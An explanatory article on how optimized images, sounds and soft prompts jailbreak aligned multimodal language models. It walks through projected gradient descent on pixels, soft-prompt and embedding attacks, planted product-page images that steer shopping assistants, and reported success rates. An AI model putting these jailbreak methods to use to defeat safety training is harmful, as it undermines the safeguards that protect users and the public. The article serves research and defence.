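# Image and audio inputs as a continuous attack surface for aligned language models

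## How images and sound enter a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. An aligned model is one that developers have trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Many current models also accept pictures and recordings, which attackers can exploit. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with a copy of such a model can compute changes to a picture's pixels that make the model produce text it was trained to avoid. At the time, similar attacks using text mostly failed against aligned models. Researchers still disagree about the reason for the difference, and about how much it matters for models whose internals are secret. Their explanations all depend on what happens to an uploaded file before it reaches the language model's first layer.

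### Text: tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which the developers choose before training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 is a family of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network).

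The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row holds a vector, or list of real numbers, called the token's embedding. In the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, each embedding has 3,840 numbers, so the table contains about a billion numbers. After the lookup, the model computes everything from these vectors and no longer uses the token's spelling.

Nobody can change a token by a small amount. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with "cat" at (0.2, 0.7) and "dog" at (0.3, 0.6). A user can type either word, but an attacker who works out that (0.21, 0.70) would work slightly better than "cat" cannot enter it, because no text produces it. They can only swap one row of the embedding table for another, and even the nearest row may be far away and have quite different effects.

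### Pictures: encoder and projector

A digital image already consists of numbers. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The steps between these values are small enough that Carlini and colleagues treat pixels as nearly continuous, and an attacker can work with fractional values and round them at the end.

A typical vision-language model puts two networks in front of a language model so that it can accept images. An encoder turns the pixels into vectors that describe the picture's content. A projector then maps these vectors into the language model's embedding space, which requires at least giving them the same number of dimensions as a text embedding.

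MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the standard historical example because so much of the early attack research used it. It consists almost entirely of existing parts. The vision parts come from BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which was trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 brightness values. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. One of the two encoders tested in *BLIP-2* produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers. A second network, the Q-Former, condenses these into 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the picture's resolution. Finally, a single linear layer, which is one matrix multiplication, converts each of the 32 vectors to the length of a text embedding in Vicuna, MiniGPT-4's language model.

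MiniGPT-4's developers trained only that linear layer. They used about 5 million image-caption pairs, and the main training run took ten hours on four GPUs. Vicuna's weights stayed fixed, so anything it had learned about refusing requests came from text.

The 32 vectors then go into the sequence of text embeddings, between markers for the start and end of the image, and the user's question follows. Vicuna processes the image vectors and text embeddings in the same way. Zhu and colleagues call the 32 vectors a soft prompt, a sequence of embedding vectors, none of which has to match an entry in the vocabulary table.

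Current open-weight models mostly keep this design at a larger scale. The encoder in Gemma 4 31B has 550 million weights. It resizes the picture, cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, computes a vector for each patch and averages these vectors in blocks of three by three. In Google DeepMind's example, 72 patches become 8 vectors. The largest setting allows 1,120 vectors per picture. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model, the number of vectors also grows with the picture's resolution, and the projector is a small multilayer network. The encoder can be a tiny part of the model. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 401 million weights for the vision encoder and 2.8 trillion for the complete model.

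Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It divides an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels (6,912 numbers each), uses a single matrix to turn each patch into a vector of 3,840 numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. The model's early layers still do the work of an encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave this model the same pictures with different captions and compared the internal representations layer by layer. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the representation of a picture hardly depended on the caption, much as if a separate encoder had produced it. The model still computes its output from the pixels through an unbroken series of arithmetic operations, which limits how much the change of design matters to an attacker.

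### Sound, and designs that use discrete codes

Sound enters the model in the same way. A recording is a series of air pressure measurements, 16,000 per second for Gemma 4. The two smallest Gemma 4 models cut the recording into 40-millisecond chunks, measure the energy in each frequency band and pass the result through an audio encoder with 305 million weights, which outputs continuous vectors to the language model. Gemma 4 12B again omits the encoder. It uses one matrix to turn the 640 measurements in each chunk into a vector of embedding length, so a second of speech becomes 25 vectors.

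Some developers convert images into discrete tokens, like those used for text. *MoMa* (2024) describes Chameleon, whose learned image tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. *LongCat-Next* (2026) extends this approach to a model that handles text, images and sound all as discrete tokens. Inkling-Small, the other model that Harwath and colleagues studied, is a halfway case because it projects raw image patches but first rounds the frequency energies of sound to fixed levels. When a model rounds values or picks from a list, a small change to the input either has no effect at that step or changes the resulting code. This complicates gradient-based attacks but does not necessarily stop them.

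### Loss, gradient and the way back to the pixels

Developers align a model mainly by training it further on examples of tasks described in words (instruction tuning) and by rewarding the kinds of answers that people judged better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An attacker wants to make the model likely to comply instead, and can use the same tools as ordinary training to do so.

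Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss contains one slope for each adjustable number, which is how fast the loss changes as that number increases slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back through the layers, multiplying the effects of each layer on the next. During training, the developer uses the slopes to adjust the weights and leaves the inputs unchanged.

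An attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the backward pass beyond the language model's first layer, through the projector and the encoder, to the pixels. For a MiniGPT-4 image, this yields 150,528 derivatives, one for each brightness value.

The loss that Carlini and colleagues used rewards a particular beginning. They chose a short harmful opening and optimized the picture until the model was likely to start its answer with it. Write *x* for the picture, *q* for the user's text and *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ for the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is then

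*L*(*x*) = −[log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*, *q*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *q*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₘ | *x*, *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a token after everything that precedes it. With an opening of one token, a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.7. Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier tokens of the opening correctly, so one pass through the network is enough to compute the sum. Aiming only at the opening is a shortcut. It works because, as Carlini and colleagues observed, a model that has begun a harmful answer generally carries on with it.

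The difference between pictures and text shows up at one point in this calculation. If *e* stands for the vectors that enter the language model, the chain rule of calculus gives the slope for the picture as a product:

∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*L*/∂*e*) · (∂*e*/∂*x*)

An attacker can compute the first factor as easily for a text embedding as for an image vector. The second factor does not exist for text, because *e* comes from a lookup table and a token cannot be changed slightly. The attacker can still use the slopes to pick token swaps that look promising, but then has to try them out, which is called discrete search.

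### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input optimized to make a model do something its makers did not want. Research on adversarial examples began about a decade before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, mostly with image classifiers, where a barely visible change to an image could turn a correct label into any other. A jailbreak image is an adversarial image that makes an aligned model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

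Researchers usually limit how much the picture may change, and they call this limit the perturbation budget. A common budget caps the change to each brightness value separately. With a budget of 16/255, a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 84 to 116. Other budgets cap the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, which allows a large change in a few places if the rest stays nearly the same.

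The usual method for finding an adversarial image within a perturbation budget is projected gradient descent, which Carlini and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues.

1. The attacker starts from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for every brightness value.
3. The attacker moves each value a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.
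4. Any value that has left the permitted range goes back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model gives the desired output or the loss stops falling.

Each step replaces the picture *x* with Π(*x* − α∇*L*(*x*)), where ∇*L* is the gradient, α sets the step size and Π is the projection. In a common variant, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every value moves up or down by the same amount.

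For example, take an image with two brightness values, *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both start at 0.50 with a budget of 0.10 each, so they must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. Let the loss be (*a* − 0.9)² + 2(*b* − 0.45)² and the step size α be 0.1. The slopes are 2(*a* − 0.9) and 4(*b* − 0.45), which start at −0.8 and 0.2, so the first step raises *a* by 0.08 and lowers *b* by 0.02.

| Round | After the gradient step | After projection | Loss |
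|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.165 |
| 1 | (0.580, 0.480) | (0.580, 0.480) | 0.104 |
| 2 | (0.644, 0.468) | (0.600, 0.468) | 0.091 |
| 3 | (0.660, 0.461) | (0.600, 0.461) | 0.090 |

In round 2 the first value overshoots its limit, and the projection returns it to 0.60. It stays there while the second value gradually approaches 0.45. Without a budget, the attacker could have reached (0.9, 0.45), where the loss is zero. With the budget, the loss can't fall below 0.09. A real attack has many thousands of values and an irregular loss surface, so the attacker recomputes the slopes after every short step.

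### Who attacks, and with what access

This procedure requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker optimizes an input on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Some attackers have intermediate access, for instance when a company has secretly fine-tuned a public model and the attacker knows only the public version.

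Two kinds of attacker appear in this research, and they need different things from a picture. One is a user who wants forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon. This user writes the question, chooses the picture and has no reason to hide anything, so a picture of pure noise will do and the perturbation budget hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and set a budget too large to constrain the attack. A user who has the weights and runs the model at home gains little from the attack, because they could also retrain the model to stop refusing. The attack is more useful against a service that someone else operates.

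The other attacker is a third party who plants a picture where an honest user's model will read it. Shayegani and colleagues give the example of a seller who hides adversarial material in the text or images of a product page to make a shopper's browser assistant more likely to recommend the product. This attack may not need to overcome a refusal. The seller's task is harder, though, because the picture should look ordinary, which favors small changes to the image, and it has to work with whatever the shopper asks.

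There are four competing explanations for why optimized images and sounds succeed against aligned models. The most direct is that pixels and sound samples are continuous, so an attacker can adjust them gradually by following gradients, which isn't possible with discrete tokens. Carlini and colleagues conjecture instead that harmful text inputs also exist, but that available search methods are too weak to find them. A third possibility is that an attacker who controls more of a model's input can control more of its output. Finally, the weakness may come from training, if developers taught their models to refuse ordinary written requests but seldom showed them images, sounds or optimized inputs. Which explanation is right affects whether an attack image made on an open model should be expected to work on one with secret weights, and whether a model that accepts images and sound is harder to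 make robust in principle or only with the methods developers have used so far.

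## Why an adversarial image works like a soft prompt

The MiniGPT-4 paper calls the model's 32 image vectors a soft prompt. The term comes from prompt tuning, a method that adapts a language model to a task by training a few input vectors instead of the weights. An attacker who optimizes a picture is solving almost the same problem. Research on soft prompts, most of which involves no images, therefore helps estimate how much control a picture could give an attacker. The comparison is limited because a picture can't produce every vector.

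### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted a single copy of a large language model to serve many tasks. Retraining the weights for each task works well, but the developer then has to store a complete model per task. Lester and colleagues left the weights of Google's T5 model unchanged, placed a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input text, and trained only those vectors. If *P* stands for the extra vectors, *q* for an input text and *y*(*q*) for the desired answer, training looks for the *P* that minimizes

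Σ −log *p*(*y*(*q*) | *P*, *q*)

where the sum runs over the training examples. For each example this is the loss that Carlini and colleagues used in their attack, with the vectors *P* where the picture *x* stood.

Unlike the vectors of a written prompt, those of a soft prompt don't have to be rows of the embedding table, so gradient descent can adjust them directly. In the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. Lester and colleagues found that for this model, tuning a prompt worked as well as retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The model gave strong results with just one vector, while most of the smaller models needed more. If the same trend holds for attacks, larger models won't be harder to steer through a few input vectors, and may be easier.

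### The same problem with fewer vectors to choose from

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacking*, trained pictures in much the same way. Their target was LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They specified a desired output for every possible user text, and then looked for one picture that produced those outputs across a large set of instructions. Let *g* stand for the encoder and projector together, so that *g*(*x*) is the sequence of vectors the language model receives for picture *x*. The attack minimizes

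Σ −log *p*(*y*(*q*) | *g*(*x*), *q*)

over all permitted pictures. This is prompt tuning with the added condition that *P* must equal *g*(*x*) for some picture *x*.

Bailey and colleagues optimized an image to make LLaVA write one fixed sentence that sent the user to a website. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the image produced exactly that sentence nearly every time on 1,000 instructions held out of the optimization. Like a tuned prompt, it gave the model the same task for any input. In an early version of the paper, jailbreak images succeeded on 92 percent of harmful requests with a budget of 8/255, but on only 64 percent with no limit on the perturbation. The likely reason is overfitting, in which the model writes the affirmative opening that the loss rewarded and then stops without answering.

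Suppose the picture takes up *k* positions in the input. An attacker could then fill those positions from three sets:

- *T* contains the sequences of *k* token embeddings. It is finite, since a vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *Vᵏ* sequences.
- *I* contains the sequences *g*(*x*) that some permitted picture produces.
- *A* contains all sequences of *k* vectors, which is where prompt tuning searches.

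*T* and *I* both lie inside *A*, but *T* does not lie inside *I*, because a picture cannot produce the embeddings of every text. *T* and *I* may not even overlap. In order of increasing freedom, *T* consists of isolated points, *I* contains smooth paths, and *A* has no restrictions.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "cat" is at (0.2, 0.7) and "dog" is at (0.3, 0.6). An image encoder could turn a single brightness value *x* into the vector (*x*, 0.5). If the attacker's loss is the squared distance to (0.6, 0.9), the lowest loss is 0 with a freely chosen vector, 0.16 with a picture (*x* = 0.6), and 0.18 with a token ("dog"). If the target is (0.3, 0.6) instead, the lowest loss is 0 with a token ("dog") and 0.01 with a picture. A picture can therefore do better or worse than text, depending on where the useful vectors are.

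If no sequence of free vectors in *A* makes the model comply, then no picture or text of the same length in the same place will. Free vectors may still work where pictures and text fail, so experiments with them give only an upper limit on what a picture could do. This limit applies only to equal numbers of vectors, and a picture often supplies dozens or hundreds.

### Attacks with free vectors

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked the embeddings of several open-weight models with 7 billion weights. They added one or more free vectors after a harmful request and repeatedly applied the update

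*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − α · sign(∇*L*(*F*(*q* ‖ *e*ₜ), *y*))

Here *e*ₜ is the set of free vectors after *t* steps, *q* the embedded request, ‖ concatenation, *F* the model and *y* an affirmative opening the attacker wants. This is the sign variant of projected gradient descent without the projection, because nothing limits how far the vectors can move. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent and three other variants, but found the signed version the most stable. They didn't alter the embeddings of the request because doing so risked overfitting and worse text.

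Schwinn and colleagues optimized new vectors for each request in an individual attack. In a universal attack, they minimized the average loss over many requests to find one set of vectors that would work on all of them and on new ones. Individual attacks needed only nine steps on average to produce the affirmative opening, and they reported that this was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens. They optimized the universal attack on 130 requests, and after 90 steps it succeeded on 93.6 percent of the others. Retraining Llama 2 to remove its refusals, the obvious alternative for someone who has the weights, reached 88.8 percent after 50 steps.

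The success rate Schwinn and colleagues found for individual attacks on Llama 2 depended on which responses they counted. It was 68.5 percent when they judged the response at the first optimization step where the model gave the affirmative opening, and 100 percent when a successful response at any step was enough.

The second measure makes the attack look more effective because each request gets many chances and judging errors accumulate. The automatic judge counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so a nonsensical response could pass. If a judge wrongly passes 5 percent of failed responses, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed responses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Even with a rate of 100 percent, the attacker may not end up with vectors that work. In the universal attacks, the vectors from the last step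 did worse than those from earlier steps, so an attacker would have to notice which step had worked best.

In the same paper, Schwinn and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling without any attack. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget facts about Harry Potter. It answered 3.6 percent of their questions correctly on a single try. When they drew 100 random responses to each question and counted it as answered if any response was right, the score rose to 27.8 percent. Combining repeated sampling with embedding attacks raised it to 38.2 percent, higher than the original model's 34.5 percent on a single try.

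Counting any success is still reasonable when the attacker runs the model at home, because they can read every response and keep the best one. The success rate of one finished input matters more for someone who plants a picture on a web page, since they can't pick among the responses.

### Soft tokens against reasoning models

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, January 2025) tested whether free vectors also work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, while the Llama 2 models answer immediately. The paper used o1-preview and o1-mini, both from 2024, and called the free vectors soft tokens.

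The test used mathematics problems rather than harmful requests. Each prompt contained a problem and a marked passage, with an instruction to ignore everything in the passage. The attackers controlled only that passage, and wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. To optimize the soft tokens, Zaremba and colleagues first collected chains of reasoning that the model had written for a set of training problems. They then adjusted the vectors to make the model more likely to produce each chain followed by the wrong answer they wanted, and measured success on new problems.

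With a few unrestricted vectors, the attack soon succeeded almost every time, but the vectors grew during optimization to more than 1,000 times the norm (length) of ordinary token embeddings. Zaremba and colleagues therefore ran a second version that shrank the vectors back to the average token embedding norm every few steps. Against these capped vectors, more reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate in nearly all tasks, although the models weren't specifically trained to resist the attack. More reasoning helped least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. With enough capped vectors, the attack still worked well at the amounts of reasoning tested.

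The improvement may partly reflect a weaker search, since Zaremba and colleagues said that the cap made optimization harder and that a better attack might exist. The unrestricted result may instead overstate the model's vulnerability, because it comes from inputs very unlike any the model receives in use, and it is unclear whether any picture could have the same effect.

### Which vectors a picture can produce

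Pixel values are bounded and the encoder is a continuous function of them, so the vectors it produces from an image have a maximum length. Gradient descent has no such limit when it optimizes the vectors directly, and can make them arbitrarily long. The maximum for images differs between models and could be large.

The shape of the network also limits which embeddings an image can produce. MiniGPT-4's final linear layer converts vectors of 768 numbers into embeddings, which have 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-weight version of Vicuna. A linear layer can't add dimensions, so the image vectors span at most 768 dimensions of the embedding space. Together, the 32 image vectors can vary in at most 24,576 independent directions, compared with 131,072 for a soft prompt of the same length.

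Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, so an attacker has much more control over its image embeddings than in a model with one. A single matrix turns each image patch into a vector with fewer numbers than the patch itself. If that matrix has full rank, as trained matrices of this kind usually do, an attacker can move each patch's vector a little in any direction by changing the patch's pixels, independently of the other patches. The range of pixel values limits how far each vector can move. Within that limit, an image given to such a model comes close to being a true soft prompt.

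The perturbation budget shrinks the set of reachable vectors further, and Bailey and colleagues measured how this affects the attack's success. For the fixed sentence, budgets of 2/255 or less mostly failed, 4/255 worked reasonably well, and 8/255 worked almost perfectly. When the attacker could change only a square patch in a fixed place, a patch covering 7 percent of the image was enough for 95 percent success. A patch that appeared in a random place had to cover about half the image to do as well.

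The patches that moved around also looked different from the others. Most adversarial changes look like noise, but these contained recognizable words from the target sentence, such as "download", along with a downward arrow. An optimized picture can evidently work partly through its content, which the encoder was built to pass on, and not only by producing unusual vectors.

In a later version of the paper, Bailey and colleagues tested the overlap between images and text more directly by trying to make an image with the same effect as a chosen text prompt. Matching the prompt's embeddings didn't work, because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. They then trained the image so that the model's output probabilities matched those it gave for the text prompt. This reproduced the prompt's behavior with an 85 percent success rate. An image can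 evidently produce the same behavior as a text prompt without matching its embeddings.

Tuned soft prompts don't seem to lie close to text either, although the evidence looks mixed at first. Lester and colleagues concluded that the trained vectors were word-like because the vocabulary entries nearest to each one formed groups of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". But in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. Zaremba and colleagues similarly found that a single capped soft token ended up relatively far from all token embeddings.

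The findings are compatible, because every vector has nearest neighbors, however far away they are. The web page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports that the nearest vocabulary entries to a soft prompt trained to make answers concise were unrelated words in several languages. Their cosine similarities were about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. By comparison, among 100,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.07. The starting point may explain some of the disagreement, since Lester and colleagues often began training from the embeddings of real words, which tended to remain nearby.

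These studies support the claim that attackers and prompt tuners solve the same kind of problem with the same method. They don't show that the two arrive at the same vectors, because none of them compared the vectors that an encoder produces with those that prompt tuning finds. The 85 percent result suggests that the vectors needn't be the same.

### Small steps often fail

If smooth movement through the embedding space were enough for an attack, even a small step along the gradient should often work. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They mainly wanted to generate adversarial examples faster by estimating gradients without backpropagation, but they also tested exact gradients for comparison. They changed the embeddings of the harmful request itself, within a budget. For each model, they used only HarmBench requests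 that the model refused without an attack.

| Model (release year) | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 18.6% | 39.3% | 41.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 24.5% | 31.0% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |

A single gradient step on Qwen3-4B succeeded only 12.6 percent of the time, even though the attackers had the exact gradient and could change every number in the embeddings. The gradient at the starting point doesn't show how the slope changes farther away, or whether the model complies at any point within the allowed perturbation. Recomputing the gradient after each step helps account for the changing slope, which is consistent with the higher success rates at five and ten steps.

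The low rates don't prove that Qwen3-4B is robust. Ciosek and colleagues attribute some of them to the weakness of the attacks, and ten steps is a short search. The rates also can't be compared directly with Schwinn and colleagues' results on Llama 2, because the requests and the judging differed. But the contrast between about 49 percent success with a budget and nearly complete success without one suggests that how freely an attacker can change the input matters a great deal. Ciosek and colleagues' own token search, which had no such budget, succeeded on 49.4 percent of requests for Qwen2.5-3B, twice the rate of a single gradient step. Continuous inputs make a search easier, but an attacker still needs enough steps and enough freedom to change the input.

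*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that a language model's behavior could also change abruptly between the embeddings of vocabulary tokens, because the model receives only those embeddings during training and never the points between them. This applies to models trained on text alone, including the Vicuna model in MiniGPT-4. A vision-language model that continues training with images also receives a range of image vectors.

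### What a soft prompt can make a frozen model do

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied how much control free vectors give in principle. If a model always picks its most likely next token, a one-token prompt can produce at most *V* different outputs, one per vocabulary entry. They first constructed a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which one free vector can produce any output of *N* tokens, or *Vᴺ* different outputs. The vector lists the desired tokens as fractions. With a vocabulary of ten, the vector (0.3, 0.7, 0.0) makes the model write tokens 4, 8 and 1.

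Petrov and colleagues designed that network for the proof, and no developer would train one like it. For an ordinary model, the difference is smaller but still visible. When they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one free vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

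They then showed a limit, which comes from how transformers combine information. In an attention layer, each position in the input takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that add up to 1. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* without a soft prompt. Adding one vector *s* in front, at position 0, changes the weights to

*A*′ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ (1 − *A*′ᵢ₀)

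where *A*′ᵢ₀ is the weight that now goes to *s*. Suppose a word gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three other words, and the new vector takes half of the total. The weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still counts twice as much as the second. If *t*ᵢ was the layer's output at that position and *W* is the matrix that the layer applies to its inputs, the new output is

*t*′ᵢ = *A*′ᵢ₀ *Ws* + (1 − *A*′ᵢ₀) *t*ᵢ

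The added vector pulls the layer's output toward the fixed vector *Ws*. Unlike a change to the weights, it can't make the layer compare the user's words in a new way.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the limit on a small transformer they had trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer and not just at the input, did not. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, had already ranked it above trained input embeddings and ordinary text prompts in expressive power, so a soft prompt at the input should also fail on a task where prefix-tuning fails.

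The equations hold for a single layer with a given input. In a deep network, a soft prompt changes the first layer's outputs, which changes the next layer's inputs, so attention can shift there. The derivation also assumes that the vectors come before the user's text, as the image does in MiniGPT-4, so it doesn't cover the free vectors that Schwinn and colleagues place after the text. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, where they argue that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

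This limit offers little protection against jailbreaks. Petrov and colleagues found that trained vectors can bring out skills the model already has and sometimes combine them. That is usually enough for a jailbreak, because a model learns to continue all kinds of text before its developers train it to refuse, and the attack only has to bring back the earlier behavior. The Harry Potter experiment fits this account, since repeated attacks recovered facts that the model seemed to have lost.

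The limit does restrict what the attacker gains. A picture is unlikely to make a model give a correct answer that it couldn't have worked out before its safety training. Most success rates don't account for correctness. Schwinn and colleagues, for instance, checked whether the model responded to a harmful request but not whether the response was correct.

Evaluators can use the same property. Nordby (2025) proposes soft prompts to test what a frozen model can do, because ordinary prompts may fail to bring out an ability it has. A developer could train a soft prompt for a dangerous task and see how well the model does. Success would show that the model has the ability. The trained vectors would be of little use to people who can only send the model text.

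### Other ways to submit vectors

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can feed vectors into its first layer, as Schwinn and colleagues did. Commercial services generally don't allow this. Zaremba and colleagues therefore called soft tokens an unrealistic attack and considered gradient-based attacks through images more realistic. But Petrov and colleagues mention calls for model providers to accept trained prefixes from customers, since these are an efficient way to adapt a model. A provider that agreed would give customers access to all of *A*, with no encoder in between, unless it restricted the vectors in some other way.

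Shared soft prompts would be another route, since a tuned prompt is a small file that works with an unmodified model and one user could easily pass it to another. The recipient can't read it to find out what it does. In their paper on soft prompting, Bailey and colleagues argued that this could leave deployed models open to malicious manipulation. A company could reject any vectors far longer than token embeddings, which would have caught OpenAI's unrestricted soft tokens but not the capped ones.

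## The view that continuous inputs are the weak point

Shortly before Carlini and colleagues published their attack in June 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) jailbroke MiniGPT-4 with an optimized image. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, they argued that adding vision to a language model makes it easier to attack and harder to defend.

The argument starts from the fact that pixel values are continuous and that an image has many of them for an attacker to adjust. Researchers had spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples without solving the problem, and a language model that accepts images has the same weakness. An attacker can choose whichever channel is easier, text or images, while the developer has to protect both. An attack could also do more damage than it would to a classifier, which can only give a wrong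 label, because a language model can write anything and other software may act on what it writes.

### One picture and 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues optimized a picture to make hateful text more likely, without asking the model for anything. They prompted the original LLaMA model, which had no safety training, for derogatory sentences and kept 66 of them: 21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about the human race. If *y*ᵢ is one of these sentences, the attack minimizes

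Σ −log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

over all permitted pictures *x*. The losses in the earlier attacks included a user request *q*. This one doesn't, so nothing in it rewards the model for complying with a request.

They then paired each finished picture with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each request from the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. Some of the pictures started from a photo of a panda and had a perturbation budget, which limited how much the photo could be changed, while another started from random noise and had no limit. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a text attack that Qi and colleagues ran for comparison.

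| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Optimized picture, budget 16/255 | Optimized picture, no budget | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

With no limit on how much its pixels could be changed, the adversarial picture tripled the success rate for identity attacks (hateful text about a group of people) and nearly doubled it for disinformation. But MiniGPT-4 wasn't well defended, since it already complied with about half of the requests about disinformation or violence when shown an ordinary picture.

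The percentages fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests across the four rows. If that is right, the last row covers only three requests, and the overall success rate was about 40 percent with an ordinary picture and 82 percent with the unlimited one.

The effect extended surprisingly far beyond the 66 hateful sentences used to optimize the picture. The picture made the model more willing to give instructions for crimes, although none of the sentences contained any. In one example, Qi and colleagues asked for help with a murder 100 times. With the ordinary panda photo, the model refused 70 times, and with a version altered by at most 16/255, it complied 78 times. The model also wrote identity attacks on groups that the sentences never mentioned.

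Qi and colleagues explain this through prompt tuning, where a few examples are enough to adapt a frozen model to a task. In their account, the 66 sentences serve as examples of how a model without safety training writes, and the picture moves the whole model toward that behavior. An attacker can therefore use one picture for many purposes and pass it on to people who couldn't have made it.

Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-weight chat model of Llama 2, which had stronger safety training. Meta had aligned Llama 2 with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, using examples from people who had tried to break it. Qi and colleagues kept its weights frozen when they added vision, so the attack can't have succeeded because vision training weakened the model's refusals. They gave the model 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out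 toxic continuations and scored its output with an automatic classifier. The share of toxic continuations rose from 9.2 percent with an ordinary picture to 52.3 percent with the most effective adversarial one. For MiniGPT-4, it rose from 34.8 to 67.2 percent.

The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence of a jailbreak than the hand-judged answers, because the classifier detects profanity and insults, not compliance with harmful requests. Another automated test used 1,000 harmful prompts to MiniGPT-4. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4 percent of the answers without an attack and 20.7 to 24.7 percent with adversarial pictures, depending on the picture. The tool misses many harmful answers, so the true rates were probably higher.

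The pictures had some effect on models other than the one they were made on. The most effective of the four made on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's toxicity rate from 9.2 to 17.9 percent, but the one made without a perturbation budget didn't raise it at all. In the conference version the next year, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) added that OpenAI had cited their work in its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the vision version of GPT-4. OpenAI had found similar problems in its own tests before release and added protections.

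### The comparison with text

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of input by replacing the picture's 32 vectors with the embeddings of 32 text tokens. They minimized the same loss on the same sentences for the same number of steps, using a discrete search method from 2020. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation but still ended with a higher loss than even the picture attack with a budget of 16/255.

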